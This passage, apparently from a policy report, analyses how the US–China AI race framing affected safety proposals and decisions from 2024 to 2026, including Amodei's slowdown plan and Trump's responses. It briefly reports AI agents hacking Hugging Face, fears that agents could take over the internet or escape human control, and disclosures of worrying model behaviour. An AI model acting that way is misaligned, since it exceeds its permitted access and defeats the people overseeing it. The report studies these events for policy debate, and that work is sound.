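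Talk of allegiance moves the debate further from questions of probability. Calling a policy "a gift to China" claims only that it would help China, but readers can easily hear an accusation of disloyalty. "Gambling with our lives" also divides people into sides, with humanity against AI companies. In either camp, a member who questions the size of the threat can look disloyal.

### How each side supplies the other's evidence

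Clark's essay and Sacks's reply show how these descriptions reinforce each other. Clark said that people were refusing to face the danger. Sacks replied with an accusation about Anthropic's strategy, which Clark's readers could take as another refusal to face the danger. Anthropic kept asking for regulation, which Sacks's supporters could take as proof that he was right about the strategy.

When Sacks questioned Anthropic's motives, Amodei replied partly by affirming the company's loyalty to the United States. In a statement carried by Crypto News Navigator, he said that Anthropic and the administration both wanted to ensure that "America advances and secures its lead". He may have been sincere, but a company that has to establish its patriotism before it can discuss a risk faces the kind of burden we would expect from the speech route.

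By the end of 2026, the same event could fit both sides' accounts. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day, and concluded that the companies didn't trust themselves or each other. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted their column and added that perhaps the companies just wanted to block new competitors. Rivals would jointly request regulation whether they agreed on a danger or had formed a cartel, so the request alone can't show which is true.

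Publicity adds to the problem. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, observes that the most extreme views of AI risk were the ones that reached the public, because "fear sells". A safety advocate who predicts extinction gets more attention than a moderate who wants more testing, so accelerationists mostly see predictions of extinction. Safety advocates probably get a similarly skewed view of accelerationists, whose most quoted lines are about toasters and cults.

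Officials may respond by wanting to hear less from everyone. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability" in Washington. This is some evidence that speaking about AI had become politically risky, but the reason seems to have been domestic politics as much as China.

The camps might disagree just as much if they were perfectly polite. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 study from the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people with opposing views. One group put the chance that AI would end or permanently cripple humanity by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the other at 0.12 per cent. They spent weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, and the answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only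 about a twentieth of the gap.

The participants were experts and skilled forecasters, and the sceptics among them weren't necessarily accelerationists. The result still suggests that more civil discussion would not bring agreement about the probability of catastrophe. It doesn't show how accurately either camp sees the other. Researchers could measure that by asking each camp to guess the other's views on China, regulation and the chance of extinction, then comparing the guesses with the real answers. Political scientists have done this with Democrats and Republicans, and found that members of each party think the other is more extreme than it is.

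## How safety advocates disagree about beating China

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe see talk of a race with China as an obstacle to caution. But two of the best-known arguments for staying ahead of China come from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, who both think advanced AI could escape human control.

### Aschenbrenner's four steps

Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a long series of essays, in June 2024. He began by extending past trends in computing power and algorithms, and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027. AI systems could then take over AI research, and he expected them to make a decade of progress in a year or less.

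The second step is that a small lead could become a decisive military advantage. At ten times the old pace, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces with far better technology quickly defeated a very large Iraqi army.

Turning to politics, he expected the Chinese Communist Party to wake up to AGI and warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake", in a passage that Transformer quotes. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy to stay ahead. The lead helps with safety only in the fourth step, by giving the United States time it can use for alignment.

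Someone could accept the first step and reject the second. The American economy is nearly 1,200 times the size of Afghanistan's, and the United States spent $2.3 trillion on its war there, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Most wars are limited, and the side with better technology may care less about winning. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI lead would let a country get its way everywhere. It is a weaker answer to Aschenbrenner's main fear, that a rival could disable America's nuclear forces, because that war would not be limited.

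The second and fourth steps are also in tension. The faster AI improves, the more a lead matters, but a three-month lead still gives alignment researchers only three months. Aschenbrenner hoped that AI systems would do much of the alignment work too. If they can't, or if nobody can trust them to, the lead adds very little safety.

### Amodei's alliance of democracies

Amodei set out his own plan in October 2024, in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about the benefits of AI. He called it an "entente strategy", after the French word for an alliance, and credited the idea to a draft from RAND.

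In this plan, allied democracies build powerful AI quickly and keep the most important chips from their rivals. According to Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries can then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face the allies' superior military.

Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of the lead for safety, whereas Amodei proposed in 2024 using it to spread democracy. A country can't fully do both, because if the allies slow down for a year to work on alignment, they lose much of the superiority that was supposed to persuade everyone else to join them.

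Amodei returned to the subject in January 2025, after the release of DeepSeek's R1. He wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the best models, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he argued, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The Chinese government would see that possibility more as a threat. Scholars of international relations have also long disputed whether a world with one dominant power is stable.

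### Slowing down without falling behind

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

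Amodei proposed slowing the rate at which models become more capable. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He wrote that current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

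The plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the other side is complying.

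*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that any slowdown among democracies is "limited by the lead" that American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If the American companies slow down by more than that lead, the Chinese projects will pull ahead.

Export controls are meant to loosen the limit. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, to stop smuggling, and to prevent Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad. He also wanted better security at American companies and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*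 had already listed chip controls among the policies that safety advocates had focused on so far.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. He still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Amodei said in early December that he would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

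Amodei is therefore asking China to accept limits on its own AI while the United States keeps restricting its access to chips. His essays are much clearer about what American companies should do than about why Beijing would agree.

### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's lead in AI research at only a few months. If both are right, democracies can't gain that much time just by slowing down and using up their lead. And a country that uses up its whole lead ends up level with its rival, which is when the race model predicts the least caution.

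One answer is that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group worried about human extinction. Their earlier plan put an international agreement before serious American regulation, but by August 2026 they thought it might be better to start with American regulation.

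How long the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on how much its delay also slows China. Suppose the lead is four months. If China doesn't slow down at all, the United States can slow by four months before it loses the lead. If each month of American delay also delays China by half a month, the United States can slow by eight months, and if it delays China by three-quarters of a month, by 16. For the United States to slow by a full year, two-thirds of the delay would have to carry over to China. Nobody has a good estimate of the real share. Export controls and better security could also work against each other here, since a company that can't copy American models has less to lose when they stop improving.

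Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, argues that measuring the lead in months misses America's main advantage, which is computing power. The United States has about nine times as much of it for AI as China, and a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one. When the two laboratories' models are equally good, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory's research may be 1.9 times as fast.

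On that estimate, the American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29 per cent of its own computing power. With 57 per cent, it would have twice as much computing power for research as its counterpart and work about 1.4 times as fast, while using the other 43 per cent on safety and security. The advantage in deployment would be larger. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over to run AI systems in its economy and armed forces.

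Parrack also thinks that going slower may lose little time overall, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

This is the best version of the claim that a lead makes restraint possible, because it identifies the resources that restraint would require. But it relies on export controls. Parrack considers what would happen if they failed, or if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If the American laboratory's advantage fell from 3.5 times to two, the laboratory would need half its computing power just to keep level. Companies also might not use their spare computing power for safety. One option proposed by Lifland and colleagues would require them to use, for example, 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for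 safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else.

### What China would do with a lead

In "China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race" (November 2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the US-China Commission's proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project. Jacob Helberg, a member of the Commission, had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely found that the Commission's report, nearly 800 pages long, gave no evidence for this and mentioned AGI only a handful of times, in the parts that recommended building it.

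Lovely's criticism seriously undermines the proposal for a crash programme, but it is a weaker objection to Amodei's rule about slowing down. Even if Beijing had no plan to build superintelligence, a Chinese company could overtake American companies that had stopped improving their models just by carrying on with its ordinary business.

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter about education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei's claim of a "grave danger" from a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries could lead in benchmarks, cyberattacks, robotics or the number of factories that use AI.

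Bauschard's example of a lead that would matter is a Chinese AI system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure, when American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. The danger would come from that specific gap in ability, and people could learn almost nothing about the gap from a ranking of models. He would judge any claimed lead by whether it works outside a test, whether the other side has countermeasures, and whether it will last beyond the next release.

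Amodei does give one mechanism, which is that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard replies that somebody first has to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers. This is true but not very reassuring, because China already makes most of the world's commercial drones, and an advantage in AI might be more dangerous in a country that already has the factories.

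Bauschard is more convincing about the danger of a large American lead. He cites a March 2025 report from FP Analytics, Foreign Policy magazine's research arm, warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects before it was too late. Amodei treats a bigger lead as more room for caution, but if Bauschard is right, increasing the lead beyond some point makes war more likely, and neither of them can say where that point is.

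### Who would be more careful

The usual reply to calls for restraint is that restraint may let someone less careful take the lead. Amodei makes this argument, saying that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

Whether taking time is safer depends partly on how careful China would be. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the United States builds superintelligence in a hurry, 4 per cent if it takes its time, and 20 per cent if China gets there first. If hurrying would guarantee an American victory, taking time is safer as long as it keeps the chance of a Chinese victory below 37.5 per cent. If China would be exactly as careful as an American company in a hurry, with a risk of 10 per cent, taking time is safer unless it makes a Chinese victory certain. This counts only the risk of an accident.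 Someone who also thinks that a safe Chinese victory would be terrible, as Amodei does, will tolerate less delay.

There is little evidence that China would be less careful. Shultz, a journalist who supports Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, complains that Amodei offers no evidence for this claim, and doubts that American companies are "carefully preventing" anything. The same week, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. China spends little on safety research, which supports Amodei's claim, though it does require assessments of chatbots.

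Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI in general might escape human control while treating China's AI as an obedient servant of the state. This isn't quite fair, because Amodei says that the Chinese projects may lose control of their AI and that if they don't, they could use it to dominate other countries. The gap in his argument concerns the United States. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the country would still control AI that had become powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

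Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI who fears a catastrophe, doesn't believe that good practice is enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example, and that this race encourages its competitors to race as well. He considers the example "woefully inadequate".

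Mowshowitz supports, from what he knows of them, the three chip bills that Amodei asked Congress to pass: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He also agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. So a safety advocate can reject Amodei's optimism about control and still share most of his policy on China. Keeping chips from China makes sense even to someone who doesn't want Americans to build a dangerous system, because it leaves fewer people able to build one.

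### Whether anyone could check a deal

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. An evaluator inside a company can see its training runs and how it uses its computing power, neither of which is visible by satellite. But the evaluators Anthropic invited are in American companies, and Amodei has not explained how evaluators would get into Chinese ones. If the Chinese government let foreigners into DeepSeek, it would expose much more than safety practices. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem with arms control in general.

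Countries sometimes restrain themselves without inspections. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a "nuclear taboo" is much of the reason no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. American officials considered using them in the Korean War, but by the 1991 Gulf War even limited use was hardly thinkable. Other scholars dispute how much the taboo explains. The taboo also covers an act the whole world would notice at once, whereas a company can train a model it had promised not to train without anyone outside noticing.

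Even a deal that both sides could verify has to offer China something. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling China to reach a mutual agreement. A threat works as leverage only if the other side can avoid it by agreeing. This is hard to combine with refusing to loosen export controls, because controls that stay whatever China does may slow it down but give it no reason to sign.

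Supporters of Amodei could reply that the US government might keep the controls until verification worked, and only then negotiate about them. He has not ruled this out, but it would mean planning to give up the lead eventually, which was not part of the entente strategy.

### Speaking the language of security

Safety advocates who write about beating China may believe what they write, and they may also hope it will persuade officials who would ignore a warning about rogue AI. This hope has some support. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

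The Biden administration is the best example of combining competition with China and safety, since it both restricted chip exports and placed safety requirements on American developers. By January 2025, according to an Axios report that Transformer cites, every move was calculated to keep China from reaching advanced AI first. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which contained the safety requirements, on his first day in office, while the chip controls survived in a weaker form. The argument about beating China had done more to protect the chip controls than the safety requirements.

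It then became an argument against the latter. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, and David Sacks said Trump had been right to revoke it because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". This is the loyalty argument, and the case for a lead does not rule it out. An official can also adopt Aschenbrenner's first three steps and leave out the fourth. The Commission's Manhattan Project proposal, published a few months after his essays, looks very much like that, although its members may not have got the idea from him.

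Amodei's September essay was a fair test of whether a tough line on China protects a call for caution from criticism. He agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, limited the proposed slowdown to the size of the American lead, and asked for tighter controls. Within days, Leavy still called the plan a gift to China. One hostile article is weak evidence, though, and a plan without those concessions might have been received much worse.

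Experiments and polls bear only indirectly on this disagreement. State legislators engaged as readily with Schiff and Schiff's emails about ethics as with those about competition, so advocates may not need the China argument to get attention. Support for limits on AI fell in the 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, but its questions presented China as a reason to hurry. Voters might react differently to Amodei's argument, which presents China as a reason to tighten export controls and secure the laboratories while slowing down. A useful experiment would give two groups of congressional staff the same safety bill, each with one of the two arguments for it, then show both groups an opponent's claim that the bill helps China and compare how well their support held up.

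Safety advocates can also make security arguments that aren't specific to China. When DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download, they could have warned about releasing powerful models in general, which would have applied to Meta as well. Most of the alarm in Washington was about the company being Chinese, and officials who learn to fear Chinese AI may not learn anything about AI in general.

The drawback is clearer in China. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", although he was writing as the head of a company. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, noted that Amodei wanted both a wider American lead over China and China's eventual cooperation. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times report republished by People's Daily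 Online, attributed the proposals to self-interest, much as Sacks does in Washington.

DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu's distrust of Anthropic is harder to dismiss than criticism from state media. The subtitle of Zhang's article about Liu's post mentions "the boy who cried wolf". Amodei needs people in both countries to believe him, because his second step requires help from Washington and his third requires an agreement with Beijing.

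## What happened when the framing entered policy decisions

Amodei's slowdown required help from Washington, where politicians had already cited the race with China to argue against milder safety measures. Six government decisions from 2024 to 2026 show what happened to that argument in practice.

| Date | What was at stake | Did the person deciding cite China? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's AI safety bill, SB 1047 | No | Veto |
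| January 2025 | Biden's executive order on AI | No, but an adviser did a week later | Repeal |
| February and June 2025 | The British and American AI safety institutes | Britain no, the United States partly | New names |
| November and December 2025 | State AI laws | Yes | Congress declined to block them, so Trump issued an order |
| May 2026 | Government review of new models before release | Yes | A 12-day delay |
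| September 2026 | A slowdown by the leading companies | Yes | Trump refused |

A politician's stated reason for a decision is poor evidence of its cause. Politicians who oppose regulation on principle still need an argument that others will accept, and the risk of China catching up persuades more Americans than a general dislike of rules. They would probably cite China whether fear of it had changed their decision or only made the decision easier to defend. Failing to mention China is also poor evidence that it played no part, because a governor can worry about China and leave it out of an official letter.

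Timing helps show whether the race framing influenced a decision, since a reason that first appears afterward can't have caused it. It also helps to know what the decision-maker had already promised, and whether they decide differently in other cases where China is just as relevant.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for yearly outside audits. The state attorney general could have sued them over serious harm.

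The campaign against the bill invoked China, most directly on the website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for. In its August 2024 letter to Wiener, OpenAI put more emphasis on the bill's effects on California, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. OpenAI also argued that the federal government should regulate AI because the technology mattered to American competitiveness and national security.

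Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message did not mention China, and it used the word "race" only for the effort "to regulate a technology still in its infancy". He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

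When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He may have been more worried about those companies moving to Texas than about China winning an AI race, and prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Talk of a race had grown louder in Washington by then, so it evidently didn't stop him from regulating AI. But SB 53 required much less of the companies than SB 1047, and he may have wanted a bill they would accept.

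### The repeal of Biden's order

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. A week later, on the day DeepSeek's success sent Nvidia's shares down, Sacks complained that the order had "hamstrung" American companies while China did nothing similar.

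DeepSeek can't have caused Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, because Republicans had already promised it in their July 2024 platform. They argued that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and that passage doesn't mention China. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office as one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda, and revoking that many at once didn't require a specific reason for each.

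Sacks's argument could still have made it harder afterwards for anyone in the administration to suggest bringing the reporting rules back, though nobody has shown that anyone wanted to.

### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around the time of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed his country's institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not cover bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

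Kyle justified the change by citing national security and economic growth, and didn't mention a race against China. Lutnick came closer to describing a race. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and he assigned CAISI to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and secure American dominance of international standards.

The British decision has other explanations. Kyle announced it three days after Vance's speech in Paris against "hand-wringing about safety", when Britain badly wanted good relations with Washington. "Security" was also a fair description of much of what the institute already tested.

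The institutes' work changed less than their names. In July 2025 the British institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which suggests that officials still worried about losing control of AI. It was still testing new models in 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). CAISI signed agreements with the leading American companies to test models before release. Officials in both countries seem to have decided that "safety" had become an awkward word and that they could continue most of the work under another one. Britain, at least, did lose work on bias. If a new name kept people from proposing other projects, there would be no record of them.

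### The push against state AI laws

On 18 November 2025 Trump asked Congress to replace "a patchwork of 50 state regulatory regimes" with a single federal standard. Otherwise, he wrote, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". According to Quartz, he also argued in the same post that state rules threatened economic growth and that some states wanted to put "woke" ideas into AI models.

The same day, during a visit by Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Trump claimed that the United States was "leading by a lot". Both statements could be true if a large lead can disappear quickly. But Trump treated the lead only as something to protect, although a large lead should also leave time for some delay, and in the race model it allows the leader to be careful.

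Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although supporters of the ban had also cited competition with China. Many Republicans cared more about protecting children online and about their own states' powers.

The argument about China failed to persuade the legislators it was aimed at, so Trump, who already accepted it, did as much as he could without them. His executive order of 11 December described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them.

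The companies' interests are enough to explain why they wanted the measure. A company that sells AI in all 50 states would prefer a single set of rules even if China had no AI industry.

### The order that Trump put off for 12 days

The May 2026 postponement is the closest thing to a direct test, because the president was about to sign a specific text and gave the race as his reason for not signing it.

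The order grew out of concern about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was better at hacking than any earlier model. Anthropic had restricted who could use it for fear that criminals would attack critical infrastructure with it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the order. Most of the draft dealt with the government's own defences. It called for stronger protection of federal networks, more cybersecurity staff, and a Treasury-led clearing house to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

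The disputed part was a voluntary review. A developer could ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency would help set the threshold using classified tests. If the model met it, the developer could give officials and "trusted partners" access up to 90 days before release, so that they could find and fix weaknesses that hackers might exploit. The drafters anticipated the main objection and wrote that nothing in the section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

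The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air.

Trump said that he didn't like "certain aspects" of the order. The first reason he gave was that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that he also cited the jobs that AI was creating and concluded, "I really thought that could have been a blocker."

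Sacks had left his White House job in March but still attended briefings on the order the week of the ceremony, and had reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. On the morning of the ceremony he called Trump, which one official said he did "unbeknownst to anybody". Kahn reports that Musk and Zuckerberg made similar calls, and that there were also attempts to get Vice President Vance's staff to raise concerns.

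Sacks reportedly told Trump that a voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice, slow down releases and hand China the lead. He also worried that a future administration could easily make the review compulsory. This last worry has little to do with China, since an opponent of regulation would have it even without foreign competitors.

People close to the decision gave other explanations. One told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Government departments had also been fighting over the order for weeks, and both the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies wanted to run the tests. When the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested a system like the approval of new drugs, Trump's chief of staff publicly rebuked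 him. These accounts are compatible. Trump's dislike of regulation, the absences from the ceremony and three calls from billionaires could explain his change of mind without much influence from the argument about China.

Trump's reason also fits the draft rather badly. The 90 days would have come before a model's public release, and the draft would have let a company train its next model or use the new one in its own research during that time. The review would therefore have slowed America very little in a race to AGI, though three months matter more in a race for customers. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the review, accept that a company taking part would sell its product later than one that didn't. They also note a concern raised by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute that the pace of releases, recently six models in three months, could have swamped CAISI. But a company that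 found the delay too harmful could have refused to take part, so Trump's objection makes most sense as a fear of what the review might become.

The companies in the race disagreed about whether the order threatened them. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the review. Musk and Zuckerberg, who were also developing advanced models, called to object.

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. It kept the central idea by requiring the White House to produce, by 1 August, a framework for evaluating models before deployment, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*. Lawfare's editors call the signed order "a version" of the draft, which leaves open whether Trump's objections changed the 90-day window, the choice of agencies or the promise not to require licences.

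The race argument is therefore known to have delayed the policy by 12 days, but its effect on the wording is unknown. Either the revision removed whatever had endangered America's lead, or the danger was never as great as Trump had suggested. In the days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had also signed a letter asking him to require tests of powerful models, a much stricter policy than the one he postponed.

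### Who the "traitors" were

The heads of three of the leading American companies in the race supported Amodei's September 2026 proposal for a slowdown. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that this support made Trump's reply odd. On Sunday 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject.

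He was much angrier the next morning, in a post on his social network, Truth Social. Raw Story's *'Traitors beware': Trump goes berserk at dire calls to address existential threat* (2026) quotes it through to its last line. The post has seven sentences, and their order matters:

1. The only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.
2. The administration has kept AI "people", including Amodei, from misbehaving, and his current pose as a "perfect little angel" is fake.
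3. The government already has great criminal and regulatory power over "these companies".
4. "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and only China is happy about it.
5. Whoever wins AI wins.
6. America is leading China and everyone else.
7. "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!"

Trump did not say whom he meant by "traitors". The only critic the post names is Amodei, whom Trump accuses of hypocrisy in the second sentence. The warning in the last sentence fits best with the "conspiracy" in the fourth, which is against data centres as well as AI. Amodei would be an unlikely member of that conspiracy, since his company needs a great many data centres. Still, the post is too ambiguous to establish whether Trump was calling Amodei a traitor.

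Opponents of data centres are a likelier target. On 31 August, two weeks earlier, Trump had written that communities would reject data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", and that China would exploit the movement against them, according to The National (2026). "Leakers" may refer to the aides who, according to press reports, were urging him to announce AI regulations in a prime-time address. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, took the warning as aimed at AI critics in general, and many readers must have done the same. Because the threat was vague, more people could worry that it applied to them.

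Being called a traitor by the president goes further than the loyalty argument. A critic can dispute the claim that a slowdown would help China by discussing chips and timelines, but a person called a traitor may need a lawyer and has to defend their character before discussing policy.

The legal part of the threat had some substance. On 16 September the Justice Department reminded the public that anyone who acts publicly as an agent of a foreign power must register with the government or face up to five years in prison. The notice did not mention AI or data centres, and it affirmed the right to free speech. Hampton (2026), in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*, relays the journalist Ken Klippenstein's view that Trump's posts show whom the notice was aimed at. The timing is suggestive, but the department may have had other protests in mind.

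Klippenstein's suspicion followed a request in June from Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, for the department to investigate foreign influence behind opposition to data centres. Cotton alleged that there was a network led by the Chinese Communist Party. A foreign government may well try to inflame a real local dispute, and that would deserve investigation. But the investor Kevin O'Leary, who had claimed that China was paying opponents of his planned data centre in Utah, later admitted that he had "no evidence", and two groups he had named sued him for defamation.

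It is hard to say how many people these threats silenced, because newspapers would have had nothing to report when someone decided to keep quiet. The most prominent critics carried on. Amodei published a second, more detailed plan in November, and other company leaders joined him in asking for limits. They had lawyers, money and easy access to journalists. A local campaigner against a data centre or a Chinese-born engineer at an AI laboratory has much less protection, and people like these may have kept quiet.

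### How Johnson and Bessent used the argument

House Speaker Mike Johnson made the China argument more politely. On CNN on 13 September he said that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium", a remark that Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, reports. He explained that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). (He presumably meant "overtake".)

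Amodei had proposed a slowdown no longer than America's lead, so that China would not overtake it, rather than a moratorium. Others, including Jacob Coxon, who had mentioned a temporary ban, had asked for something closer to what Johnson rejected. But if all the proposals are treated like the strictest one, the race becomes an argument even against measures that would reduce the lead little or not at all.

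Johnson suggested a meeting with the heads of the companies instead, and one took place at the White House on 29 September. He said that morning that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary. Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026) quotes him from CNBC as saying that the companies "see the handwriting on the wall" and wanted to assure the public that they would act safely. This argument relies on trust in the companies. A voluntary rule would slow a company that obeyed it as much as a compulsory rule with the same content, so the race with China gives no obvious reason to prefer the voluntary one. Johnson would have to argue that a compulsory rule also brings paperwork, lawsuits and mission creep, which may be true.

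On 8 September, at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as saying "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins. He spoke several days before Amodei's essay appeared, so he was not replying to it.

Taken literally, these remarks imply near-maximum enmity, and in the race model, someone with that view accepts a great deal of risk. Bessent did not behave that way. He led much of the administration's response to Mythos and, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein, was reportedly among the officials who wanted the May order signed. In early October he criticised "alarmism" from people who offered no solutions, but he also told Axios that AI laboratories must own the risks they create. He said the United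 States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026).

Bessent had already explained in June how he reconciled competing with China and talking to it. He argued that China was willing to talk about AI because America was ahead, so America had to stay ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. His argument is close to Aschenbrenner's hope of negotiating from a position of strength. An official can evidently believe firmly in the race and still support domestic testing and talks with China. If Sacks and Bessent both think that losing to China would be a disaster but disagree about a voluntary review, something other than the race must explain their disagreement.

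### Decisions that went the other way

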